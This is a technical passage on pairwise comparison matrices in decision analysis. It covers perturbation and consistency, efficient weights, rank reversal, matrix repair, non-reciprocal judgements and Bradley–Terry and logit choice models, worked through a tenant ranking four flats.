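A comparison matrix is simple perturbed if it differs from a consistent matrix in one entry and its reciprocal. It is double perturbed if it differs in two entries and their reciprocals. Suppose four flats are worth 8, 4, 2 and 1 to a tenant, who answers accurately except when comparing flats 1 and 4. Flat 1 is worth 8 times as much as flat 4, but the tenant says it is worth only 2 times as much.

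In 2001, András Farkas and Pál Rózsa worked out how such changes affect the eigenvalues and the principal eigenvector. Farkas (2014), in *Appraisal and Development of Transportation Systems Using Multiple Criteria Decision Making Methodology*, sets out their results. If one entry of a consistent matrix for n options changes by a factor of δ, the principal eigenvalue λ satisfies

λ³ − nλ² = (n − 2)(δ + 1/δ − 2).

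The tenant's δ is 1/4, so λ is 4.249 and the consistency ratio is 0.092. The matrix passes Saaty's test even though one answer is wrong by a factor of four. Solving the equation for δ gives the largest single error that keeps the ratio within 0.1. This limit rises from a factor of 2.8 with three options to 4.2 with four, 6.3 with five and about 23 with ten, because one wrong answer affects the ratio less when there are more good ones.

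The mistake is much easier to see by checking triads. Flats 1, 2 and 3 form a consistent triad, and so do flats 2, 3 and 4. The triads 1, 2, 4 and 1, 3, 4 are inconsistent. Flat 1 should be 8 times as good as flat 4, whether we go through flat 2 (2 × 4) or flat 3 (4 × 2), but the direct answer is 2. The only comparison these two triads share is the one between flats 1 and 4. This method doesn't work with three options, because they form only one triad.

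Two wrong answers are harder to locate if they share an option. Equal errors in comparing flat 1 with flats 2 and 3 cancel out in the triad of flats 1, 2 and 3. Ábele-Nagy, Bozóki and Rebák (2016) point out in *Efficiency analysis of double perturbed pairwise comparison matrices* that with four options, two such errors produce a simple perturbed matrix, the same kind that a single error produces. The tenant would have given the same answers if the flats were worth 2, 4, 2 and 1 and the tenant had overrated flat 1 fourfold against both flat 2 and flat 3. A single error is a simpler explanation, but the matrix doesn't prove that only one answer is wrong.

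Ábele-Nagy and colleagues also combined two collections of empirical matrices and found the smallest number of answers that would have to change to make each matrix consistent.

| Options | Matrices | None | One | Two | Three | More |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 14 | 16 | – | – | – |
| 4 | 154 | 4 | 16 | 38 | 96 | – |
| 5 | 19 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 11 |
| 6 | 173 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 168 |
| 7 or more | 206 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 205 |

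With six or more options, almost no one gives answers that are perfectly consistent except for a few wrong comparisons, because rounding to the answer scale is enough to make the others slightly inconsistent. It is more realistic to assume that people make small errors everywhere and an occasional large one. The analyst can then look for a large error by checking whether one comparison appears in all the most inconsistent triads.

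### Weights that ignore the mistake

The geometric mean method gives the tenant's flats weights of 2, 1.41, 0.71 and 0.5. It moves the wrong answer only part of the way to the correct value of 8, and it distorts four of the five correct answers.

| Flats compared | Tenant's answer | Geometric mean | Least absolute misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 2.83 | 4 |
| 1 and 4 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
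| 2 and 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 4 | 4 | 2.83 | 4 |
| 3 and 4 | 2 | 1.41 | 2 |

The last column comes from minimising the sum of the absolute misfits, which is the maximum likelihood method for Laplace errors. Faramondi, Oliva and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing ranking stability in interval pairwise comparison matrices*, credit this method to Cook and Kress (1988). The method recovers the true weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 exactly. Least squares spreads the error because squaring penalises one large misfit more than several small ones with the same total. The true weights have a total absolute misfit of ln 4, or 1.39, compared with 2.08 for the geometric mean weights.

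No other weights give a total misfit as low as 1.39. The direct and indirect answers in the triad of flats 1, 2 and 4 differ by a factor of four, so the misfits in that triad must add up to at least ln 4, or about 1.39, whatever the weights. To keep the total over all comparisons that low, every comparison with flat 3 must fit exactly. But the triad of flats 1, 3 and 4 has the same discrepancy, so the comparison of flats 1 and 4 must account for all of it.

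This argument works only if at least two triads fail. With three options there is only one triad, so the method can place the whole misfit on any of the three answers, or divide it among them, without changing the total. If every answer instead contains a random error of similar size, the geometric mean is more accurate.

### Efficient weights

The eigenvector method can give inefficient weights, meaning that other weights would fit some judgements better and none worse. *Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method* (Bozóki and Csató, 2026) gives an example with a consistency ratio of 0.074. Someone judges option 1 to be 2, 4 and 7 times as good as three other options, but the eigenvector weights make it only 1.96, 3.63 and 6.52 times as good. Raising option 1's weight by 2.2% brings all three ratios closer to the judgements and leaves the ratios between the other options unchanged.

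*Efficiency analysis of simple perturbed pairwise comparison matrices* (Ábele-Nagy and Bozóki, 2015) uses a simple test for efficiency found by Blanquero, Carrizosa and Conde. In this test, an arrow goes from option i to option j whenever w_i/w_j is at least a_ij. The weights are efficient exactly when one can follow arrows from any option to any other.

If you can't get from every option to every other by following arrows, some group of options has no arrow leaving it. Each option in that group has too little weight relative to every option outside it. Raising all the group's weights by the same small factor improves those comparisons and affects no others, so the weights were inefficient. Now suppose the arrows do connect every option to every other, and some new weights fit every answer at least as well. Where an arrow runs from i to j, the ratio w_i/w_j is already at least as high as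 the answer, so w_i can't grow by a larger factor than w_j. Since you can follow arrows from any option to any other, all the weights must grow by the same factor, which leaves every ratio unchanged.

Blanquero and colleagues proved that geometric mean weights are always efficient. The misfits in each row add up to zero, and misfits between two members of a group cancel, so the misfits between the group and all other options also add up to zero. The group therefore can't have too little weight in every one of those comparisons.

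Ábele-Nagy and Bozóki proved that the eigenvector is efficient for every simple perturbed matrix. The tenant's matrix shows why. Its eigenvector weights are 3.86, 2.64, 1.32 and 1, which give flat 1 too little weight relative to flats 2 and 3, and flat 4 too much. Raising flat 1's weight or lowering flat 4's would improve the comparisons with flats 2 and 3, but would push the ratio of flat 1 to flat 4 further above the tenant's answer of 2. Ábele-Nagy and colleagues extended the result to double perturbed matrices by finding a loop of arrows in every case. The result can't extend to all matrices with three wrong entries, because changing three entries is enough to make any four-option matrix consistent, including those with inefficient eigenvectors.

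The problem can also occur when inconsistency is low, as a family of matrices constructed by Bozóki shows. In one of them, option 1 is twice as good as each of three other options, and those three form a cycle in which each beats the next by a factor of 1.5. The three get equal weights by symmetry, so giving option 1 exactly twice their weight would fit three answers perfectly. But the eigenvector equation gives it 2 × 3/(λ − 1) times their weight, which is less than 2 because λ exceeds 4 in any inconsistent matrix for four options. Here it is 1.92, and the consistency ratio is 0.047. Weakening the cycle brings the inconsistency arbitrarily close to zero, but option 1 still gets less than twice the weight of each other option.

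Bozóki and Csató cite simulations in which the eigenvector was inefficient for about 10% of random matrices with four to six options, and for fewer than 1% with 17 or more. Nobody has found a general condition that separates efficient cases from inefficient ones. In the examples above, corrections of 2% and 4% remove the inefficiency, so it seems a less serious fault than the eigenvector's dependence on how the analyst words the question.

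Requiring efficiency also leaves many possible weights. Furtado and Johnson (2026), in *Rank Reversals in Efficient Vectors for Pairwise Comparisons*, describe all the efficient weights for a matrix using loops that visit every option once. The answers around a loop multiply to 1 if they are consistent. Each loop with a product below 1 defines a set of efficient weights, those with w_i ≥ a_ij w_j at every step from option i to option j. Together these sets contain all the efficient weights. There are at most (n−1)!/2 sets, or 181,440 for ten options.

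The tenant's matrix has two such loops. The one from flat 1 to 4 to 3 to 2 and back to 1 gives the conditions

w1 ≥ 2w4, 2w4 ≥ w3, 2w3 ≥ w2 and 2w2 ≥ w1.

The true weights and the geometric mean weights both satisfy them, and so do weights of 2, 4, 2 and 1, which rank flat 2 first. Furtado and Johnson show that, if no answer is a tie, there are always efficient weights that contradict as few stated preferences as possible. An analyst who cares most about order can therefore minimise these contradictions without giving up efficiency.

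### The smallest change that reverses a ranking

Different reasonable weights can rank different flats first, so the analyst may want to know how much the answers would have to change to alter the ranking. Szybowski, Kułakowski and Ernst (2023), in *Almost optimal manipulation of a pair of alternatives*, study this for geometric mean weights, with dishonest experts in mind. There is no smallest change that moves one option above another, because a slightly smaller change would always work too. But there is a closest matrix in which the two options tie, if we measure distance by the sum of squared changes in the logarithms of the entries.

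If two options' utilities differ by g, the closest tie requires changing their direct comparison by g and each option's comparisons with the others by g/2. In the tenant's matrix, flat 1 leads flat 2 by a factor of 1.41. For them to tie, the answer for that pair must fall from 2 to 1.41, and four other answers must change by a factor of 1.19. The two flats then share a utility halfway between their old ones, and the other flats keep theirs. If errors are independent and have standard deviation σ in log form, the distance to the tie divided by σ is the number of standard errors between the two utilities. The distance therefore measures the same thing as the probability of a reversed order, but the analyst can calculate it without knowing σ.

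A dishonest expert might prefer to change as few answers as possible. Lowering only the answer for flats 1 and 2 from 2 to 1 produces a tie, and any lower answer puts flat 2 ahead. *Manipulation of individual judgments in the quantitative pairwise comparisons method* (2022) measures the difficulty of manipulation by the number of comparisons changed, regardless of the size of each change.

Farkas derives the exact range in which one wrong answer reverses two options under the eigenvector method. With three options and a consistency index of 0.01, the answer is off by a factor of 1.53, which is enough to reverse the two options if the better one is less than 1.33 times as good as the other. Options further apart keep their order, so Farkas goes too far in concluding that the method cannot give the true ranking if a matrix is even slightly inconsistent. The geometric mean would fail in the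 same cases, since the two methods agree for three options.

The analyst may not know which pair is vulnerable to reversal. In *Robustness to rank reversal in pairwise comparison matrices based on uncertainty bounds*, Faramondi, Oliva and colleagues (2023) search for the smallest changes that reverse the order of at least one pair. In their work on ranking stability, experts can give a range for each answer, and the researchers look for a small change that causes as many reversals as possible. If even small changes cause several reversals, the experts have reason to revise their judgements.

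### Repairing the matrix

An analyst can correct the answers before computing weights, instead of computing weights that tolerate a mistake. In *On pairwise comparison matrices that can be made consistent…*, Bozóki, Fülöp and Poesz (2011) look for the fewest answers to change to make a matrix consistent. The tenant's matrix needs only one change, from 2 to 8. In 2015, the same researchers looked for the fewest changes that bring an inconsistency index below a limit.

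In *Mixed-integer linear-fractional programming model and it's linear analogue for reducing inconsistency*, Rácz (2022) explains how to find the fewest answers that must change to bring Koczkodaj's index K within a chosen limit. Taking logs turns the limit on K into a limit on the gap between the direct and indirect answers in each triad. A yes-or-no variable records whether each answer changes, and the program minimises the number of changes. Rácz tried the method on 137 empirical matrices with 3 to 16 options. In 105 of them, full consistency took no more changes than reducing K to 0.1. But some matrices became consistent only after more than 30% of the answers were changed.

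Minimising the number of changed answers can also leave several solutions tied. In one of Rácz's examples, a12 is 1/3, a23 is 1/2 and a13 is 1/5, which gives a K of 0.17. Changing a12 to 9/25 lowers K to 0.1, while changing it to 2/5 lowers K to zero, and each counts as one change. Rácz therefore maximises the fall in K per changed answer, which favours 2/5. However, changing a13 to 1/6 or a23 to 3/5 would also lower K to zero with one change.

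The analyst could minimise the size of the changes instead of their number. Suppose the limit on K is 0.5, so that direct and indirect answers may differ by up to a factor of two. Minimising the sum of the absolute changes in the logarithms of the answers raises the tenant's wrong answer from 2 to 4 and leaves the others unchanged. Minimising the sum of their squares raises it only to 2.83 and alters four correct answers by a factor of 1.19.

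All these repairs risk replacing the person's view with the analyst's. Suppose the tenant compared flat 1 with flats 2 and 3, then learned that flat 1 was damp before comparing it with flat 4. Flats 1 to 4 are now worth 2, 4, 2 and 1, so the tenant should take flat 2. But the answers are the same as before, and the minimal repair changes the only one the tenant gave after learning about the damp. The repaired answers are perfectly consistent, but they lead to the tenant being advised to take flat 1.

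The danger is smaller if the analyst only suggests changes to the tenant, as Rácz intends. But a suggested answer of 8 may still influence a tenant who is unsure. The analyst could instead show the tenant the conflicting answers and ask what explains them, without proposing a number.

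## What does it mean when the two directions of a comparison disagree?

Analysts usually fill in the reverse of each comparison themselves. If they ask for it instead, a tenant who has judged flat 1 twice as good as flat 2 may say that the two are equally good. The matrix is then non-reciprocal, and the contradiction involves only two options.

*Some notes on non-reciprocal matrices in the multiplicative pairwise comparisons framework* (Mazurek and Linares, 2024) reports that several empirical studies have found such contradictions. *Dealing with Non-Reciprocal Matrices in the Additive and Fuzzy Preference Relations* (Mazurek, Linares and Calvo Pascual, 2025) describes one study about forest management, in which participants filled in half of the matrix and answered the reverse questions a month later. None of the matrices was reciprocal, but one answer that is a single step off is enough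 to make a whole matrix non-reciprocal, and some participants may have changed their minds during the month.

Other experimenters asked people who knew the Analytic Hierarchy Process every question in both directions, in random order and without revealing the purpose. The answers still departed substantially from reciprocity, and participants generally preferred the weights calculated without assuming reciprocity. That is a good reason to ask in both directions, but it doesn't show that the disagreements mean anything, since a second answer improves the weights even if both answers contain only random error.

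Sometimes the two answers come from different people. In an example from *Heuristic Rating Estimation Approach to The Pairwise Comparisons Method* (2013), one examiner rates candidate 4's social skills twice as high as candidate 1's, another rates the two candidates equal, and all other pairs tie. Applying the eigenvector method directly to the matrix of these ratings gives candidate 4 a weight of 0.292 and the other three 0.236 each. Candidate 1 gets the same weight as candidates 2 and 3 because the rating of 2 appears only in candidate 4's row. But rating candidate 4 above candidate 1 should also count against candidate 1, so the analyst should combine the two directions before computing weights.

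### Splitting the answers

Suppose the tenant gives the usual answers of 2, 3 and 4, and the analyst then asks the reverse questions. The tenant says that flat 2 is as good as flat 1, flat 3 is a third as good as flat 2, and flat 3 is half as good as flat 1. The two answers about flats 2 and 3 agree. But in both comparisons involving flat 1, the tenant rates it twice as highly when the question names it first.

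Let x_ij be the logarithm of the answer for option i over option j. The analyst can split each pair of answers into half their difference and half their sum:

k_ij = (x_ij − x_ji)/2 and h_ij = (x_ij + x_ji)/2.

Swapping i and j changes the sign of k but leaves h alone, so mathematicians call them the antisymmetric and symmetric parts. The first shows which flat the tenant prefers, and the second shows how far the answers lean towards whichever flat the question names first. Undoing the logarithms gives these factors:

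| Flats i and j | i over j | j over i | Preference for i | Lean towards the first-named flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 1/3 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 1/2 | 2.83 | 1.41 |

Keeping only k averages the two directions in log form. The result is the reciprocal matrix closest to the original, with distance measured by the squared changes in the logarithms. An earlier paper by Magnot uses a matrix's distance from the reciprocal matrices as an index of how far it departs from reciprocity.

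According to Mazurek and colleagues, Saaty suggested discarding one of the two answers at random. This wastes information, because if the errors in the two directions are independent, averaging both answers gives each estimated gap between utilities half the variance of using only one.

### Magnot's model

Magnot calls the averaging "brutal reciprocal projection", because it throws away h without asking whether h contains anything useful. In *Noisy Nonreciprocal Pairwise Comparisons*, Magnot proposes a perturbation model that keeps it:

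x_ij = u_i − u_j + s_i + s_j + ε_ij.

The u_i are the utilities, the s_i describe a distortion of the scale, and ε_ij is a random error, with a separate one for each direction. Both u and s sum to zero. A positive s_i raises both answers about any pair that contains option i, so it favours whichever option is named first.

The distortion cancels from k, and the utilities cancel from h:

k_ij = u_i − u_j + (ε_ij − ε_ji)/2,

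h_ij = s_i + s_j + (ε_ij + ε_ji)/2.

The analyst can therefore estimate u and s separately by least squares. As in the geometric mean method, the estimate of u_i is the average of row i of k, counting the zero on the diagonal. For s, let r_i be the sum of h_ij over all the other options j. If there were no errors, r_i would be (n−1)s_i plus the sum of the other distortions, which is −s_i because they all sum to zero. That makes r_i equal to (n−2)s_i. With errors, least squares gives

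s_i = (r_i − the average of all the r's)/(n−2).

The tenant's estimated utilities are 0.462, 0.251 and −0.713, which correspond to weights of 0.47, 0.38 and 0.15. The first three answers alone gave weights of 0.56, 0.32 and 0.12. The estimated distortions are 0.231 for flat 1 and −0.116 for each of the others.

Since the utilities depend only on k, an analyst who averages the two directions and ignores the distortion gets the same utilities and ranking as one who models it. Magnot proves this and concludes that the model's main contribution is to the stated uncertainty.

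### When distortion cannot reverse a preference

A large enough distortion could make the tenant favour the worse flat when the question names it first. Magnot gives a condition that rules this out. Let S be the largest of the |s_i|, and let g be the smallest gap between the utilities of any two options. If 2S < g, no distortion reverses a preference.

To prove it, take any two options with u_i > u_j. The distortion s_i + s_j lies between −2S and 2S. Without random error, the answer for i over j is therefore at least g − 2S > 0, and the answer for j over i is at most −g + 2S < 0, so both answers favour option i.

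The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the two most distorted options may not be the two closest in utility. It also does not cover random errors. It matters most to an analyst who asks about each pair only once, since averaging both directions removes the distortion from the estimated utilities, whatever its size.

Magnot turns the condition into an index, 2S/g, and treats values near or above 1 as a warning. For the tenant, the index is 0.462/0.211, or about 2.2. A second index compares the overall size of the fitted distortions with that of the fitted utility differences. It shows whether distortion is widespread, but not whether it affects a close pair.

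### From residuals to probabilities of rankings

After estimating u and s, the analyst subtracts the fitted values from the answers to get residuals e_ij. Magnot assumes that the errors all have variance σ², and that the two errors for the same pair have correlation ρ. Two averages then provide estimates of σ and ρ:

R = the average of (e_ij + e_ji)² over all pairs,

C = the average of (e_ik − e_ij − e_jk)² over all ordered triples of different options.

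If the residuals were the true errors, R would average 2(1+ρ)σ². C would average 3σ², because it combines three answers about three different pairs. Magnot therefore estimates σ² as C/3 and ρ as 3R/(2C) − 1.

When people answer in both directions, the variance of the estimated gap between two utilities is (1−ρ)σ²/n, where ρ is the correlation between the two errors. If the errors are independent, this is half the 2σ²/n that applies when people answer in one direction only. But perfect reciprocity may only reflect memory. A tenant who answers 1/2 to the reverse question because they remember answering 2 repeats the same error with the opposite sign. Then ρ is −1 and the variance is 2σ²/n again, so the second question adds no information.

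To get probabilities for whole rankings, Magnot draws many sets of utilities from a normal distribution centred on the estimates, with the variances and covariances that the model implies. The probability of a ranking is the share of draws that produce it. The same draws give the probability that an option comes first or finishes in the top three. These probabilities are usually easier to explain to a client than a probability for each of the n! possible rankings.

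For the tenant, σ is 0.27 and ρ is 0.47. Flat 1 leads flat 2 by 0.21, and the standard error of each gap is 0.11. The ranking 1, 2, 3 has a probability of about 97%, and the ranking 2, 1, 3 has nearly all the rest. If the analyst treats the distortion as noise instead of fitting it, σ rises to 0.33 and the probability of 1, 2, 3 falls to about 94%. Magnot describes this effect, in which the ranking stays the same but confidence in it falls.

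However, both probabilities are too high. The utilities depend only on k, so only errors in k matter. The analyst can estimate these from how badly the fitted utilities match k. Here each of the three misfits is 0.135, with one degree of freedom. That makes the standard error 0.19 and raises the chance that flat 2 is really better than flat 1 from 3% to 13%, or to 23% with a t distribution. The calculation doesn't use h, so the result is the same whether or not the analyst believes in the distortion.

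### Magnot's numerical illustrations

The first illustration has no distortion. Four options have utilities of 0.15, 0.05, 0 and −0.20, and Magnot adds errors to the 12 answers. Averaging the two directions produces a cycle in which option 1 beats 3, 3 beats 2 and 2 beats 1. Least squares then ranks the options 3, 2, 1, 4, although the true order is 1, 2, 3, 4. All 12 errors favour the worse option in the pair, so Magnot also runs 100,000 simulations with independent errors at each of four noise levels.

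| σ | Averaged answers contain a cycle | Estimated ranking is wrong | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.015% | 2.3% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 3.2% | 18.2% | 0.9% |
| 0.15 | 11.1% | 34.5% | 5.1% |
| 0.20 | 19.7% | 47.4% | 11.0% |

These error rates follow from the variance formula. When σ is 0.05, the standard error of a gap is 0.025, so options 2 and 3 are two standard errors apart and should swap 2.3% of the time. Magnot presents the results as a warning about averaging, but the proposed model uses the same estimates of u, so it would produce the same wrong rankings.

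The second illustration keeps σ at 0.10 and ρ at zero while the distortion grows. The four utilities are 0.30, 0.12, −0.06 and −0.36, and at full strength the distortions are 0.08, 0.03, −0.03 and −0.08. Twice the largest distortion is 0.16, just below the smallest gap between utilities, 0.18, so no preference reverses. Magnot calculates that an analyst who treats the distortion as noise would estimate σ as 0.122 and ρ as 0.33, while one who fits it would recover the correct values.

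The second half of this claim is too optimistic, because fitting s also absorbs some random error, which Magnot's formulas do not correct for. With four options and independent errors, the average values of R and C imply a σ of about 0.087 and a ρ of about −0.33.

The illustration also fails to support the conclusion that treating distortion as noise makes the ranking look less certain. The probabilities depend on (1−ρ)σ², and with the inflated estimates this is 0.67 × 0.0149, or 0.0100. The correct values give 0.0100 too. The higher σ and the higher ρ cancel out, so the probabilities are unchanged. More generally, leaving the distortion in the residuals changes the estimate of (1−ρ)σ² by a positive amount times

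2/3 − (n−2)/(n−1).

This is positive for three options, zero for four and negative for five or more. With a larger matrix, an analyst who mistakes distortion for noise would therefore be too confident in the ranking, which is the opposite of Magnot's conclusion.

### A uniform bias towards the first option

Perhaps the most obvious reason the two directions disagree is that people favour whichever option the question mentions first. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey about AI regulation, asked respondents to choose between pairs of proposals, and they picked the first in 55.8% of 128,151 choices. The survey balanced the proposals' features between the two positions, so the first had no advantage except its position. This balancing also keeps the bias out of the estimated preferences, as averaging the two directions does in a matrix.

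Magnot's model cannot represent such a bias. If every answer favours the first option by the same amount c, then every h_ij equals c, and fitting this would require every s_i to equal c/2. But the s_i must sum to zero, so the fitted s_i are all zero and c remains in every residual. If there are no other errors, R is 4c² and C is c², so the estimate of ρ is 5, which is impossible for a correlation, and the implied variance of the gaps is negative. When other errors are present, the estimates may look reasonable, but the bias still lowers the estimate of (1−ρ)σ² by 4c²/3, which is why the model understated the uncertainty in the tenant's ranking.

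The requirement that the s_i sum to zero may look like a harmless convention, as it is for u. But adding a constant to every s_i raises every answer by twice that constant. With three or more options, the data determine s without any such requirement. For three options,

s_1 = (h_12 + h_13 − h_23)/2,

and similarly for the others. This gives the tenant distortions of 0.347, 0 and 0, which match h exactly and place the whole problem with flat 1. Magnot's version implies that the tenant leans against the first-named flat when comparing flats 2 and 3, although those answers mirror each other perfectly. It also hides a reversal. Flat 1 leads flat 2 by 0.211, but naming flat 2 first adds 0.347 in its favour, so the fitted answer to that question favours flat 2.

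Dropping the requirement or adding a constant c to the model would solve the problem. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) adds such a constant to a Bradley–Terry model, in which the log odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference between their utilities. It reanalyses a study in which participants judged which of two images showed something moister, with each pair shown in both orders. The estimated order effect was −0.001, with a 95% interval from −0.054 to 0.056. This is more likely because the participants had little or no bias than because they saw both orders, as the paper suggests. Showing both orders stops an order effect from distorting the utilities but would not remove the effect.

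A uniform lean can also be real. Mazurek and colleagues mention exchange rates, where transaction costs break reciprocity. If every currency exchange costs 2%, someone who changes euros into dollars and back ends up with about 96% of the original sum, and every h_ij is about −0.02. Averaging the two directions gives sensible relative values for the currencies, but a trader who ignored h would overlook the transaction costs.

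### How much disagreement to accept

Mazurek and colleagues propose an acceptance threshold modelled on Saaty's 10% rule. They add up |x_ij + x_ji| over all pairs and accept a matrix if its total is among the lowest 10% of totals for random matrices. The printed formula counts each pair twice, but the worked examples and tables count it once, so a total is comparable with the tables only if it also counts each pair once.

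The limits are generous. On a scale from −100 to 100, the limit for eight options is 1,550, or about 55 points per pair, while random answers disagree by an average of 67 points per pair. For all 28 pairs, someone could say that one option is 55 points better than the other, then call the two equal when asked the other way round, and still pass. The total also doesn't show whether the disagreement comes from a lean towards the first-named option or from random error. The analyst would learn more about what to ask next by checking whether the h_ij mostly have the same sign, or are large only for pairs that contain one particular option.

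An alternative is to treat a comparison as unresolved if its outcome depends on the order. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) does this with language models that judge which of two research ideas is better. It presents each pair in both orders and separately reports the verdicts that flip, because averaging would hide them. Only the stable verdicts go into its Bradley–Terry model. Listing the unstable pairs is useful, but leaving them out of the model can exaggerate the gaps between options. Suppose option A wins 60 cases in both orders, option B wins 20, and the verdict flips in another 20. If the flipped cases are left out, A wins 75% of the remaining cases. Counting each flipped case as half a win for each option gives A 70%.

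## How are utilities recovered from choices that are not fully consistent?

People who answer ratio questions report how much more they like one flat than another, but a single choice shows only which flat they prefer. People also do not always choose the same way when they face the same choice again. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite evidence that choices between risky options are about 75–85% consistent on average. Thurstone saw that this inconsistency is useful because it shows how far apart two options are in utility.

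### From choice frequencies to utilities

A random utility model turns this idea into numbers. Each time the tenant chooses, the utility of flat i is a fixed part u_i plus a random part ε_i, and the tenant takes the flat with the higher total. Economists usually assume that the random parts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability that ε_i is at most x is then

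exp(−e^(−x/σ)),

where σ sets the size of the noise.

Let d = u_1 − u_2. The tenant chooses flat 1 if ε_2 is at most ε_1 + d. Writing t for e^(−ε_1/σ), this happens with probability exp(−t × e^(−d/σ)) for a given ε_1. Over many choices, t follows an exponential distribution with density e^(−t), so averaging over t gives

P(1 over 2) = ∫ exp(−t(1 + e^(−d/σ))) dt = 1/(1 + e^(−d/σ)),

with the integral running from zero to infinity. The odds of choosing flat 1 are therefore e^(d/σ), and their logarithm is

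log odds = (u_1 − u_2)/σ.

This is the Bradley–Terry model. If a_ij is now the odds of choosing option i over option j, these odds form a comparison matrix. The matrix is automatically reciprocal, because odds of 2 to 1 for one flat are odds of 1 to 2 for the other. The model also makes it consistent, because the log odds are differences between utilities.

Suppose a researcher offers the tenant each pair of flats 60 times, mixed in with other questions. The tenant chooses flat 1 over flat 2 40 times, flat 2 over flat 3 45 times, and flat 1 over flat 3 48 times. The odds are 2, 3 and 4, the same as the tenant's ratio judgements, and again the first two imply 6 for the third. Researchers usually fit the model by maximum likelihood, which sets the utilities so that each flat's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

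| Flats compared | Observed share | Observed odds | Fitted share | Fitted odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | 66.7% | 2 | 64.2% | 1.79 |
| 2 over 3 | 75.0% | 3 | 72.5% | 2.64 |
| 1 over 3 | 80.0% | 4 | 82.5% | 4.72 |

The fitted odds are close to those from the geometric mean method, which gives 1.75, 2.62 and 4.58 for the same matrix. They differ slightly because an 80–20 split gives a less precise estimate of log odds than a more even split, so the fit adjusts the third comparison more than the others.

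Choice frequencies have an advantage over ratio judgements because the analyst can calculate how much discrepancy to expect by chance. The gap between 6 and 4 is 0.41 in logs. Its standard error is 0.52 with 60 independent choices per pair, so these choices are no evidence against the model. With 600 choices per pair and the same shares, the standard error would be 0.16, and the discrepancy would be hard to attribute to chance.

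Thurstone's version of the model uses normal errors instead of Gumbel errors. The difference between two normal errors is also normal, so the consistent matrix contains normal scores instead of log odds. The normal score of a share is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which that share of a normal distribution lies. For shares of two-thirds and three-quarters, Thurstone's version predicts that the tenant will choose flat 1 over flat 3 86.5% of the time, compared with 85.7% for Bradley–Terry. The two versions differ more when choices are lopsided. If both shares were 95%, the tenant would choose flat 3 over flat 1 about once in 360 times under Bradley–Terry, but only about once in 2,000 under Thurstone's version.

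### Utilities in units of noise

Choice frequencies depend only on d/σ, the utility difference divided by the noise, so doubling both the utilities and the noise leaves them unchanged. The estimated utilities are therefore in units of noise. Suppose a careful tenant and a distracted one care equally about the difference between two flats. If the distracted tenant's choices contain twice as much noise, the estimated utility difference for that tenant will be half as large. The same problem arises when analysts combine choices with stated judgements, since the two kinds of data may contain different amounts of noise.

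Perfectly consistent choices reveal how a person ranks the options, but some inconsistency is needed to get a finite estimate of the distances between them. If the tenant chooses flat 1 over flat 2 in all 20 of 20 choices, the likelihood is (1/(1 + e^(−d/σ)))^20, which keeps rising as the gap d grows. The data support only a lower limit: with 95% confidence, the tenant chooses flat 1 at least 86% of the time, which means odds of at least 6.2. With more than two options, the estimates are finite only if, for every way of dividing the options into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Chen and Liu avoid infinite estimates by putting a ceiling on 1/σ, but for a perfectly consistent person the estimate equals the ceiling.

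The distances also depend on the noise being the same for every pair. Suppose the tenant finds it hard to choose between flats 1 and 2 and picks each half the time. The landlord then offers flat 1 with the rent reduced by €1 a month. Nobody would choose the old rent over the new one, so the log odds for that pair are enormous. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the tenant should then also choose the cheaper flat 1 over flat 2 nearly every time, but saving a euro a month will hardly change how often the tenant picks it. The frequencies partly reflect how easy the options are to compare, and the model treats this ease as a large difference in utility.

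Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2020), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, assume much less. A person who strictly prefers one option need only choose it more than half the time, and the error rate can vary from pair to pair. Their method picks the preference, from a class of possible ones, that contradicts the fewest observed choices. They prove that this preference converges to the true one as the number of randomly drawn questions grows. The main condition is that if one option is at least as good as another, some option near the first is strictly preferred to some option near the second.

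Their method could handle the €1 discount, because it uses only which option is chosen more often. A drawback is that when the data are limited, many different preferences may contradict equally few choices. The method also produces only a ranking. This matters less for gambles, because if a person maximises expected utility, a full ranking of gambles determines the utility function up to the choice of zero and unit.

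### When people choose their own probabilities

In a random utility model, the tenant sometimes chooses the worse flat because of a passing disturbance. Perturbed utility gives a different account of the same frequencies. The tenant picks the probabilities p_i of choosing each flat so as to maximise

Σ p_i u_i − c(p),

where c(p) is a cost that depends on the probabilities. The cost might represent the effort of making sure that the best flat wins every time, or a taste for variety.

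A common choice is c(p) = σ Σ p_i ln p_i, which is σ times the negative of entropy. Entropy is highest when all options are equally likely, so this cost penalises probabilities that concentrate on a few options. Since the probabilities must sum to one, at the maximum

u_i − σ(ln p_i + 1)

has the same value for every option. Solving for p_i gives

p_i = e^(u_i/σ) / Σ e^(u_j/σ),

known as the logit rule. With two options, it is the Bradley–Terry formula again.

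Suppose σ is 1, flat 2 has a utility of zero and flat 1 has a utility of ln 2, or 0.69. The tenant does best by choosing flat 1 two-thirds of the time, which gives a total of 1.10 after subtracting the (negative) cost. Choosing flat 1 every time would give only 0.69. Sometimes taking flat 2 is therefore not a mistake, and an adviser who made the tenant always take flat 1 would do harm. In a random utility model where the ε_i are slips of attention, the same advice would help.

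Random utility and perturbed utility models can predict the same choice frequencies. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002), as described in Dong and Mononen's *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (2026), showed that for a fixed set of options with given utilities, maximising perturbed utility with a convex cost can produce the choice probabilities of any sufficiently regular random utility model. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015) worked out the conditions that choices from different sets of options must satisfy if the cost is a sum of separate terms, one for each option's probability.

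The shape of the cost affects the utilities that an analyst recovers. With a quadratic cost, c(p) = (κ/2) Σ p_i², the probability of choosing flat 1 over flat 2 is

1/2 + (u_1 − u_2)/(2κ),

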